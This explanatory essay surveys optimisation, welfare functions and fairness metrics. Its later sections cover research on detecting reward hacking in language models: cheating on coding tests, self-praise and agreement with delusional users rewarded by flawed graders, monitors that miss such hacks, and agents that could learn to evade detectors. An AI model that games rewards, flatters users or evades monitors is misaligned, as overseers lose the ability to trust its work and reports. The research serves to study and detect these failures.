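Equal shares encouraged people to keep their units and rely on others to refill the pool. Under the proportional rule, anyone who gave nothing back received nothing the next round, and so could never give again. The learned planner also cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, after which it offered them a generous share to draw them back. It shared more equally when the pool was full. Players earned about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, the next best. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4.

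*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, also describes a simple rule that the researchers wrote after examining the planner. When the pool holds R units, the rule divides a fraction (R/200)²² of it equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned. The equally divided part is about 10% of the pool when R is 180, 32% at 190 and 100% at 200. Players earned about as much under this rule as under the planner, and their earnings were more equal. Under a planner retrained later, players earned somewhat more in total, but less equally than under the simple rule. Players still preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand.

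In a final experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row under either the retrained planner or the proportional rule. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule. As people gained experience with the planner, they adapted in ways that made it work better.

These were short online games for small sums, and the players could not talk to each other or organise. The simulated players predicted real behaviour well, but they imitated people who had no particular reason to mislead the planner. Rawat cites Tacchetti and colleagues' warning that models built by imitation are not robust against strategic people who expect to be modelled. A publisher or political party whose income or influence depends on an algorithm has good reason to study it.

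### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its news feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. He said that connecting with people we care about could be good for well-being, while passively reading articles or watching videos might not be. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

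In September 2021, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz used internal company documents to report in the *Wall Street Journal* on what followed. An early version of the metric gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a significant comment, with adjustments for how close the people were. The documents also suggested a second motive, since staff were worried that comments and reshares had been falling.

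Publishers reportedly learned which posts the new feed promoted. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that BuzzFeed's divisive posts were doing well and that his staff felt pressure to make more of them. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that the change had pushed them towards attacking their opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Facebook's researchers warned of unhealthy effects on political and news content, and found that misinformation and violent or toxic material were especially common among reshared posts.

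A company spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which were growing long before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to detect and limit this. The company had also reduced the weight of predicted reshares for health and civic content. But according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend this to other topics if it would noticeably reduce interactions.

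The metric was incomplete from the start, since a long angry comment could score as high as a kind one. Publishers and parties then adapted by producing posts that exploited this flaw, which made it more serious. Studying posts written before 2018 could have revealed the flaw, but not how far publishers would go to exploit it.

The evidence about publishers consists largely of what they told Facebook, and they had an interest in blaming the algorithm. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Facebook had kept its old feed. During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with the company removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months and found no detectable effect on political polarisation. This is evidence against a large direct effect of reshares, but only weak evidence about adaptation, because publishers were still writing for everyone else's feed.

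### Does unilateral optimisation undermine itself?

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that adaptation is a basic problem for advanced AI. Developers usually train and test a system on data that doesn't react to it. Once they release the system, people, institutions and other AI systems respond to it. The harder the system exploits a pattern in its data, the more reason others have to change the behaviour behind that pattern. Trivedi and colleagues call this self-undermining and expect it to grow as systems become more capable.

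In one hypothetical case, three AI reservation services compete for restaurant tables by making phantom bookings. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to the false demand. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables while hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system does its job well by its own measure.

They define a policy as self-undermining at a given point if the small change that most improves its performance on past data worsens its performance after release. In the aid example, optimising for current need helps until aid reaches 12, then becomes self-undermining. Below 12, giving a little more aid improves outcomes both at current need and after people respond. Between 12 and 20, more aid would still improve outcomes if need stayed the same, but outcomes get worse once people respond.

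Trivedi and colleagues prove that a policy is self-undermining when others respond smoothly and in their own interest, the policy would be an improvement if nobody responded, and the responses harm the system's performance enough to outweigh that improvement. This shows how the problem can arise, but the proof assumes the hardest part, which is that the responses are harmful and strong enough. We need evidence to tell whether a particular system provokes such responses.

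People sometimes adapt only slightly to the planner's policy. If each unit of aid raised need by 0.05 instead of 0.5, the stable policy would have a loss of 42.11 and the optimal one 42.08, so a planner could safely ignore the difference. In 2017, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reviewed seven randomised trials of government cash transfers in six developing countries and found no systematic evidence that the money discouraged work. A planner that withheld aid in those countries for fear of the Samaritan's dilemma would have harmed people with little justification.

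Adaptation can also help. Suppose aid pays for training, so that need is 30 − 0.5θ. Matching aid to need again leads to 20, with a loss of 80, but the best level of aid is now about 20.9, with a loss of 79.1, so a planner that ignores the response gives too little. The players who earned more with each game under the learned planner are a real example. Another is car insurance that tracks how people drive, which Trivedi and colleagues include in a list of adaptive responses. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that drivers who agreed to monitoring became about 30% safer while they were monitored.

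Some of their other examples involve a different kind of harm. People who rely on satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, and people who use spell-checkers pay less attention to spelling. These may be real losses, but they don't make the navigation system or the spell-checker perform worse. If anything, users come to need them more. The reverse can also happen. If an epidemic forecast frightens people into taking precautions, it can turn out to be wrong while leaving them healthier. A system's performance and people's welfare can therefore move in opposite directions as people adapt, so evidence about one isn't enough to judge the other.

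Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a capable system may struggle to predict how others will respond and plan for it, because a powerful new system creates situations with no precedent in its data, people may react to the prediction itself, and there are too many actors to model. Koster and colleagues' planner shows that prediction can work well with four players and simple choices. Few of these obstacles exist in such a small game, so the result is compatible with the argument, but it does mean that the difficulty is a matter of degree.

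Trivedi and colleagues also argue that perfect prediction would not be enough, because people resist arrangements they had no part in and cannot challenge. The same experiments give this some support. Players preferred a rule they could understand even over the retrained planner, which earned them more in total, although the rule's more equal payments may also have influenced them.

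## Can the maximum of a welfare function be an outcome nobody wanted?

A planner's designers might reject the policy it finds even if it measures everyone's well-being perfectly, foresees how people will respond and correctly identifies the policy that maximises its welfare function. The outcome that the function ranks highest may be one the designers had never thought about.

Take three people and two policies. One gives them incomes of 10, 20 and 30, and the other gives each of them 14. For simplicity, treat income as well-being.

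| Welfare function | 10, 20, 30 | 14, 14, 14 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 | 42 | Unequal |
| Product | 6,000 | 2,744 | Unequal |
| Minimum | 10 | 14 | Equal |
| Equality times total income | 40 | 42 | Equal |
| Equality alone | 0.67 | 1 | Equal |

Equality here is the index from *The AI Economist*, which for n people is 1 minus n/(n − 1) times the Gini coefficient. For the unequal incomes, the Gini is 2/9, or 1/3 after scaling, so equality is 2/3 and equality times total income is 40. Without the scaling, which a designer could easily mistake for a technicality, equality would be 7/9, the score would be about 46.7, and the unequal policy would rank first.

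For three people, equality times total income equals twice the lowest income plus the middle one. The highest income drops out, so if the richest person has 30 and a government destroys 10 of it, the score stays at 40. The richest person's income gets no weight with any number of people. In *The AI Economist*, the richest agent's money therefore counted towards this objective only after taxes or trade had moved it to someone else.

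The minimum can be more extreme still. It ranks 14, 14, 14 above 13.9, 1,000, 1,000.

### Levelling down

A welfare function that measures only equality gives a perfect score to incomes of 5, 5 and 5, so it ranks them above incomes of 10, 20 and 30, which would leave everyone richer. Philosophers call this levelling down, reaching equality by making some people worse off without helping anyone. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) repeats an example from Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen, in which a lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard. Letting all three drown is the equal outcome, but few philosophers would choose it, because most egalitarians value welfare as well as equality.

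Many methods for making machine learning fair, however, measure only the gap between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can first move the Black patients whose "low risk" rating is least certain to "high risk", which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once further changes would reduce accuracy too much, the developers can still close the gap by moving white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". The program then misses more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient benefits.

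A requirement that two groups have equal detection rates is met whether both rates are 40% or 90%. Developers usually pick the most accurate model whose rates are close enough to equal, and changing the predictions for uncertain cases in both groups reduces accuracy the least. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, the worse-off group gained and the better-off group lost. This doesn't prove that the losses were needless, but developers who report only the gap between the groups can't tell whether they were.

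Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested existing fairness methods for image recognition on celebrity photographs, and every method lowered accuracy for the group that already had the lowest. This is only partly a case of an unwanted maximum, because large networks make almost no errors on their training images. The groups look equal there, and the gap appears on new images. The researchers' own method added synthetic images for whichever group was doing worst. In a test with four groups, it raised the lowest group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) also found, on three datasets, that simple fairness penalties produced models that could have been better for some group without being worse for any other.

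Something similar seems to have happened on Meta's advertising platform. After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta built a system that adjusts bids so that the people who see a housing ad resemble the people eligible to see it. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with the system applied to one ad in each pair. The system reduced the racial gap, but the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. In four of six tests with a hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw it less. The two copies of each ad went to different audiences, so differences in competition from other advertisers may explain some of this.

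The losses were probably avoidable. When Imana and colleagues instead split the budget between groups, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that a fairness rule in a simulated ad platform harmed men without helping women, and that requiring the platform to show as many ads as before prevented this.

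Designers who care about the worst-off can accidentally reintroduce levelling down. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a rule requiring the worst-off members of each group to be equally well off still compares groups, so a planner can satisfy it by lowering the well-being of the worst-off in every group.

### Utility monsters and zero points

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets far more well-being from resources than anyone else does. A planner that maximises total well-being may have to sacrifice everyone else to it.

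The monster doesn't have to be very unusual. Suppose ten people share 109 units of food. Nine of them get a well-being of √x from x units, and the other person gets either ten times as much well-being from the same food or a tenth as much. The table shows how many units that person receives.

| The unusual person gets | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the well-being | 100 | 0.12 | 10.9 |
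| A tenth of the well-being | 0.12 | 100 | 10.9 |

Maximising the minimum well-being also has a utility monster, someone who is very hard to help. That person gets 100 units and reaches a well-being of only 1, while the other nine people get one unit each. Equal shares would have given each of the nine a well-being of 3.3.

Maximising the product divides the food equally in both cases, because changing the units of a person's scale doesn't affect which outcome has the highest product. But changing where the scale starts can. Suppose everyone in the income example needs 9.9 to survive, and well-being is income above that amount. The product is then 0.1 × 10.1 × 20.1, or about 20, for the unequal policy and 4.1³, or about 69, for the equal one, so the ranking reverses. Subtracting 9.9 from everyone's income doesn't change how the sum or the minimum ranks the policies.

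The product of people's utilities is not a sensible measure of welfare when utilities are negative. Two people with utilities of −5 have a product of 25, the same as two people with utilities of 5, and lowering both to −6 raises the product to 36. A designer who uses the product therefore has to rule out outcomes with negative utilities.

In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to maximise √(U × L), where U is a welfare score for the user and L is one for the model. They chose this formula partly because it falls to zero if either score does, so training can't ignore either one. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, less than the 0.4 from two scores of 0.4. If the designers had added 1 to every score, the unequal pair would have scored higher, at 1.45 against 1.40. The choice of zero therefore affects how much inequality the formula allows.

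### When the number of people can change

Policies on health, climate and family support also affect how many people will exist. A planner who maximises total welfare should prefer twenty trillion people with a well-being of 0.1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, to ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each, because the first population's total is two trillion and the second's is one trillion. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that, on the total view, a large enough gain in the number of lives can make up for any loss in their quality.

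Maximising the average avoids that result but has other unwanted results. Suppose 1,000 people have well-being of 100. Adding another 1,000 people at 90 lowers the average to 95, while adding one tortured person at −100 lowers it only to 99.8. The average therefore ranks adding the tortured person above adding 1,000 people with excellent lives. It also ranks a single person at 101 above ten billion people at 100.

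### Should an optimiser be uncertain about welfare?

A better formula won't solve every such problem. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy a short list of plausible principles. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents one that uses four principles. They clash in a case like this:

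- P has a million people at 100.
- Q has a million people at 101. It is better than P, because everyone is better off.
- R has a million people at 102 and a vast number at 1. It is no worse than Q, because it improves the existing lives and adds others worth living.
- S has as many people as R, all at 2. It is at least as good as R if the vast number is large enough, because it replaces great inequality with equality and raises most people's well-being.

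The remaining principle is that some population with excellent lives, here P, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, such as S. But S is at least as good as R, R is at least as good as Q, and Q is better than P, so S must be better than P. No ranking can satisfy both requirements, so every welfare function must violate at least one principle.

Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a complete ranking of outcomes. The system could instead treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. At least two of the four comparisons must then stay undecided, because any three of them determine the fourth.

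Another approach is to give the system probabilities over different rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 1/4 or more. With n principles in the circle, the figure is 1/n. The system could act when one option is clearly more likely than the others to be best, and otherwise ask a human.

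Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful agent that is certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower others, while one that is uncertain of its goal will usually tolerate them. This would be a strong reason for uncertainty, but Eckersley does not prove it. An uncertain agent also still has to choose, since waiting for advice has consequences too, and Eckersley accepts that none of the ways of handling incomparable options is ideal.

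Some philosophers would instead accept one of the counterintuitive verdicts. Budolfson and Spears (2022) argue in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that no plausible theory can avoid every form of the repugnant conclusion, so it is a mistake to reject a theory for implying it. Even maximising average welfare implies a version of it. If 1,000 people already exist with welfare of −100, adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about −98, but adding a million people at 0.1 raises it to zero. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 researchers agreed that an adequate theory need not avoid the conclusion.

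Budolfson and Spears add that the dispute rarely matters for policy, because real options are limited. Even if birth and death rates moved to replacement levels immediately, the world would have about nine billion people in 2050 instead of ten billion, and emissions would be only about 10% lower. Plausible theories of population therefore all imply that we should cut emissions about as fast as politics allows.

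In reply to the general strategy, Eckersley argues that building one disputed verdict into a machine would be irresponsible while people disagree so much. This seems right for an agent that could greatly widen the range of options, since the theories agree mainly because today's range is narrow. For a hospital scheduler that can only move appointments, the repugnant conclusion is a much smaller worry than levelling down.

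### How language models divide things

A language model that allocates resources has to trade efficiency against fairness even if nobody has given it a welfare function. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 for the fairest solution to ten small allocation problems, 100 times each. They compared the answers with those of people in a 2007 experiment.

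In one problem, three people can receive goods they value at 45, 40 and 45, and 5 units of money are left over. Giving the money to the second person leaves everyone with 45. Among the human participants, 55.1% proposed this. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 in none. Overall, the models put less weight on equality than on efficiency or on ensuring that nobody would rather have another person's share.

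This may be partly because the models failed to find the equal solutions. Their explanations often described giving each good in turn to whoever valued it most. When Hosseini and Khanna let the models choose from a menu of allocations in five problems, GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60% of the time in each problem, and Claude chose it in more than 70% of its answers overall. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it.

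*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 newer models on longer problems. Each model assigned mathematics and general-knowledge questions to 12 smaller language models of varying ability, in 63 sequences of 50 questions. The researchers treated each question as a work opportunity, so a recipient's welfare was the number of questions it received. Efficiency was the number of correct answers relative to their cost, fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient, and the score was efficiency multiplied by fairness.

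| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: recipients with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| Rule: recipient with the fewest questions | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |

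Shi and colleagues multiplied fairness by efficiency so that an allocator couldn't score well by sacrificing one of them. Yet the rule that pursued only efficiency beat all 20 models, even though its allocations were far less equal than any of theirs. Shi and colleagues did not scale the Gini, which affects the result here as it did for the three incomes. With 12 recipients, scaling would lower that rule's score to roughly 23, below DeepSeek's, which would fall to roughly 28.

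The models' choices also shifted easily. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain itself in one sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening ten of the models with penalties for inequality raised their fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered their efficiency by about 6.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean towards utilitarianism. But GPT-5-High was less fair and less efficient than Claude Sonnet 4, which a preference for efficiency can't explain. They found that models rated highly as chatbots, including GPT-5, tended to rely on the recipients' initial ability ratings more than on their actual results. Some of the inequality therefore came from poor judgement about who would do the work well.

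## How can an unintended outcome be detected?

The language models that divided work unequally may have given more weight to efficiency than to equality, or they may have predicted wrongly who would do the work well. Bad outcomes often have several possible explanations, so a health service whose patients are doing badly needs tests that can distinguish between a stalled search, a bad equilibrium and a bad metric.

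### Can one agent gain by changing alone?

The standard test for an equilibrium freezes every agent except one and measures how much that agent could gain. If the agents follow a joint policy π, agent i's possible gain is

δᵢ(π) = uᵢ(bᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π).

Here uᵢ is agent i's average payoff, π₋ᵢ is the other agents' policies, and bᵢ is a best response, a policy that maximises agent i's payoff against them. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for learning in games, defines NashConv as the sum, over all agents, of what each would gain by switching to a best response. NashConv is zero exactly when the agents are in a Nash equilibrium. Researchers also use the term "exploitability" for either the average or the largest of these gains.

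The table applies the test to games from earlier sections. Welfare is the total payoff, or the shared payoff where the agents have one.

| Outcome | NashConv | Welfare | Best possible welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, all nine agents choose A | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Climbing game, both play C | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Whiff and Poof, neither pushes | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Stag hunt, both hunt hare | 0 | 6 | 8 |
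| Prisoner's dilemma, both defect | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, both cooperate | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The test detects the crowding on server A, because each of the nine agents could raise its chance of finishing from 2/3 to 1 by switching alone. But it gives a perfect score to three outcomes well short of the best, and the worst score in the table to mutual cooperation. NashConv measures whether agents have a reason to change strategy, not whether they are doing well. *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (2022) therefore reports both welfare and the gain from deviating.

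In larger problems, finding the best response requires training one agent against the others while they stay frozen. Garrido-Merchán explains that fixed opponents are part of the environment, while opponents that are still learning keep changing the problem. The training can stall, so the gain it finds is only a lower bound. A measured NashConv of zero may mean that the agents are in equilibrium, or that the search for a better response was too weak.

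### Can a group gain by changing together?

A test that let Whiff and Poof both change at once would show that their outcome can be improved, since pushing together raises the value from 6 to 10. For teams with a shared total, *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) calls a solution k-optimal if no change to k or fewer variables improves it. If each agent controls one variable, a Nash equilibrium of a common-interest game is 1-optimal.

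The number of alternatives to check grows quickly as more agents are allowed to change their actions together. With ten agents and three actions each, one agent can change in 20 ways, two together in 180 and three in 960. There are 59,049 joint profiles in all. Wider checks also require more communication. *Latency-Aware 2-Opt Monotonic Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (2025) describes a method that reaches a 1-optimal solution with two rounds of messages per step, and a version for pairs that needs five.

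Even a very wide check can miss the only improvement. In the example of the ten graduates, the reform succeeds only if all ten campaign. If they all choose charity, there are 1,023 other combinations of choices. Checking every way that up to nine of them could switch to campaigning covers 1,022 of these and finds nothing better.

In some games, no outcome passes every check. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, give the example of the prisoner's dilemma, where one player can gain by leaving mutual cooperation and both can gain by leaving mutual defection. They look for the arrangement that minimises the largest average gain per member that any group could get by deviating. With the payoffs in the table, this is a coin toss that decides which player cooperates and which defects. Either player could then gain 0.5 on average by always defecting,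 and both could gain 0.5 each by always cooperating. The total payoff is 5, so the most stable arrangement by this measure is better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation.

Liu and colleagues also compute the highest welfare available at each level of exploitability. In this game, the highest total is 2 if neither player can gain anything by deviating alone, 5 if each can gain up to 0.5, and 6 if each can gain up to 2. Requiring zero exploitability would therefore rule out the higher totals. They prove that such calculations are hard in general but manageable when each agent affects only a few others, for example when clinics along a road share patients only with their neighbours.

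### Is there a better outcome to find?

A more direct test is to compare the agents' result with that of a single program that chooses every agent's actions. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Configurable Mirror Descent*, measure cooperative agents by their optimality gap, which is the value of the best joint policy minus the value of the agents' own joint policy. In the climbing game, separate learners got 5 and a single controller got 11, so the gap was 6.

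Nobody knows the best joint policy for a large clinic network, but the health service can compare the clinics' results with those of a coordinator, a single copy of the program that chooses for all the clinics using the same data and the same score. If the coordinator does better than the separate copies, a better outcome exists. A deviation test, which checks whether any clinic could gain by changing alone, then helps to explain the difference. If no clinic could gain, the clinics are in a bad equilibrium, and if one could, its program stopped too soon. If the coordinator does no better, a better outcome may still exist, because the coordinator may also be stuck at a local optimum.

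The comparison is fair only if the coordinator has no other advantages. In *Worse Together*, for example, some coordinators could read private notes that each separate agent could not, so part of their lead may have come from this extra information. A coordinator's success also doesn't show that separate agents could match it. As Garrido-Merchán notes, a game may have several equally good joint plans, and agents that choose separately may each follow a different one.

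Designers can detect a stalled search without a coordinator by restarting it from different points. If the runs end at different scores, at least some of them stopped below the best achievable score. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the search found the best peak. If 20 random restarts all end at the same score, the designers can be 95% confident only that better peaks attract less than about 14% of the starting points. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 restarts that all end at the same score.

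The starting points also have to differ in ways that can change the outcome. Lyu and colleagues' repeated runs of the climbing game kept ending at C, because the learners always began by exploring at random. A useful set of restarts would include some in which the agents already play A most of the time. These agents would stay at the outcome worth 11.

### Do the results hold once people respond?

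A planner can pass a deviation test only because the test assumes that nobody reacts. In the earlier aid example, the stable policy gives 20 units of aid, need is 20, and the loss is 80. Cutting aid to 19 would lower need to 19.5 and the loss to about 78.1. A test that holds need at 20 puts the loss at 80.5 instead, so the planner appears to have nothing to gain from the cut.

Testing a policy twice, once with people's behaviour held fixed and once after they have had time to adapt, shows how much adaptation changes the outcome. In a simulator, the second test requires retraining the simulated people under each policy the planner is considering, and it covers only the responses that the simulator allows. In the real world, it requires a trial long enough for habits to change.

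### Measuring what the metric leaves out

All the tests so far can use the system's own score, so they can all miss a flaw in it. To find such a flaw, designers need a held-out measure, which is evidence about welfare that the system never sees or optimises. For example, the health service could survey a sample of patients six months after their visits and keep the answers away from the program.

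Programmers do something similar with hidden tests, which a cheating program should fail even though it passes the tests its author could see. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating on coding tasks, finds that this works well for clearly stated problems, where cheating solutions almost never passed every hidden test. But some cheating solutions failed even the visible tests, so an auditor who examined only the programs that passed those tests would have missed them.

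A held-out measure is much less useful if it shares the metric's flaw. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on scores from another model acting as judge. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. On a strict test of following instructions, the model scored 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus and 33.3 after training without it. On a general benchmark that also uses a language model as judge, it scored higher with the bonus (10.5) than without it (8.5). The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge gave higher scores for the same habits.

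Wang and colleagues had planted the flaw themselves, so they could track the score with and without the bonus throughout training. In six of eight runs, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell. The two scores began to diverge at step 68 in the earliest of these runs and step 478 in the latest. The model tended to discover a feature sooner if that feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones.

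Real designers have no clean score to compare with, so the researchers also tested whether a language-model agent could tell from ordinary training logs when the change happened. Their best agent compared early answers with late ones and was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read the model's reasoning one step at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs, perhaps because gradual changes in style look harmless in any single answer.

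Detection also depends on which signals designers track. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) proposes an alarm that goes off when the correlation between two measures falls by more than 0.5. This alarm might not have gone off in the simulators that Pan and colleagues used, because the correlation between proxy and true reward usually fell during training but stayed high. Watching for a sudden jump in the proxy reward would not always have worked either. When Pan and colleagues gave a traffic agent finer control over its acceleration, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell.

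### Comparing with a trusted policy

If nobody can measure welfare often enough, designers can look for strange behaviour instead. *Correlated Proxies* justifies this with the traffic simulator, where the gaming agent parked its car on a slip road. Human drivers almost never do that, and average speed was linked to short commutes only in ordinary driving.

Pan and colleagues turned this idea into a test. They chose a fairly small network with acceptable results as the trusted policy. As each unknown policy ran, they regularly compared the probability it gave each action with the probability the trusted policy would have given in the same situation. One detector used the average difference over a run, and another used the gap between the largest and smallest differences.

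The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad policy as stranger than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. Both columns use the Hellinger distance to measure difference.

| Setting and flaw in the proxy | Bad policies | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway junction, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
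| Motorway junction, speed measured only nearby | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Motorway junction, speed instead of commuting time | 7 of 23 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost omitted | 6 of 13 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector did poorly on at least one task, and a designer would not have known in advance which to use. The samples are also small. The pandemic figure of 88.1% means the detector ranked 37 of 42 pairs correctly.

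Unusual behaviour is also not necessarily harmful. If a clinic program discovered the shared physiotherapy site, its schedule would look very different from a trusted one, even though patients would benefit. Pan and colleagues also warn that an agent may learn to evade a detector used during training.

Later detectors are mostly language models that read a record of what an agent did. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested such detectors on 517 simulated coding sessions, about half of which contained cheating. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it could compare several sessions. This score reflects both missed cheating and false alarms. Detection also improved when more of the sessions in the group were honest.

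*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six inexpensive models detect cheating in 5,021 records from six collections. The best reached an AUROC of 96.2%. However, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections of long sessions with tools, and they caught a much smaller share of the cheating there. Those sessions most resemble the work of an agent that runs appointments or budgets. The collections differ in many other ways, so length and tool use may not be the cause of the drop.

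### Making a hack readable

Training usually stores what a model has learned in billions of numbers that nobody can read. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) left the model unchanged and improved its written instructions instead. Qwen3-30B-A3B does the task, while a stronger model reads the results and rewards, rewrites the instructions, and keeps versions that score higher. If the reward has a loophole, the instructions may describe it in plain language.

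They used three tasks with a deliberate flaw:

- Multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint at a wrong answer. The reward goes to the hinted answer if there is one.
- Questions from users about delusional beliefs. The reward favours agreement if the user trusts AI uncritically, and sensible answers otherwise.
- Word puzzles in which the model must criticise its own solution. The grader reads the criticism, so an honest model may lose points.

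The best instructions for each of six kinds of hint made the model choose the hinted wrong answer 94% to 100% of the time. In the word puzzles, the model avoided honest criticism in an average of 47% of answers across runs.

A monitor then looked for descriptions of the hack in the instructions and in the reasoning of models that had learned the same tasks through reinforcement learning. Its recall is the share of actual hacks for which it found a description. Among models that hacked the word puzzles more than 60% of the time, recall was 93% for instructions from optimisers told to look for hacks, and 1% for the reasoning of the trained models. Only one run whose optimiser was not told to look for hacks hacked this often, and its recall was 32%.

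The monitor also raised some false alarms. In the table, instructions count as harmful if they led to hacking in at least 40% of possible cases, and as mostly harmless if they did so in at most 20%.

| Task | Flagged instructions that were harmful | Mostly harmless instructions that the monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hints | 85% | 54% |
| Delusions | 78% | 4% |
| Word puzzles | 87% | 5% |

Most false alarms in the hints task came from instructions that told the model to hack but that it didn't reliably follow.

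Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks simple enough for a model to carry out without reasoning, which puts monitors of reasoning at a disadvantage. They expect this disadvantage to be smaller for complex hacks, such as those in coding. They tested only one model on the three tasks, and in two of them no set of instructions fully matched the reward from reinforcement learning, so the method could miss a hack that a model would learn through training. Instructions may also leave out a bad habit the model already has, and in rare cases they caused hacking without describing it.

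### Searching for loopholes before release

Designers can also use prompt optimisation to audit a reward. If the optimised instructions tell the model to copy an answer hidden in the question, the designers know what to remove before training. Biddulph and Carroll found that showing the optimiser answers from a trained model raised its reward in the word puzzles, so an auditor could also use the method to work out what a trained model has learned. SocioHack's searches audit laws and regulations in a similar way.

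If a search for loopholes finds none, the rules may be sound or the search may be weak. Planting known loopholes would help to tell which. If the search finds only 8 of 20 planted loopholes, its failure to find others is weak evidence that the rules are sound. Finding 19 would make that evidence stronger, although real loopholes may be harder to find than planted ones.

Researchers can also test the agent by planting loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds them to text-based games in a way that lets a program check with certainty whether an agent used one. This shows whether an agent will exploit a loophole it notices, but not whether the real rules contain one.

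### What the tests can't decide

Every test for a flawed metric depends on someone's judgement of what counts as a good outcome. In Pan and colleagues' study, one of the researchers labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic according to its true reward. Someone who left political cost out of the pandemic reward would label some policies differently, and the detector's 88.1% score would no longer hold.

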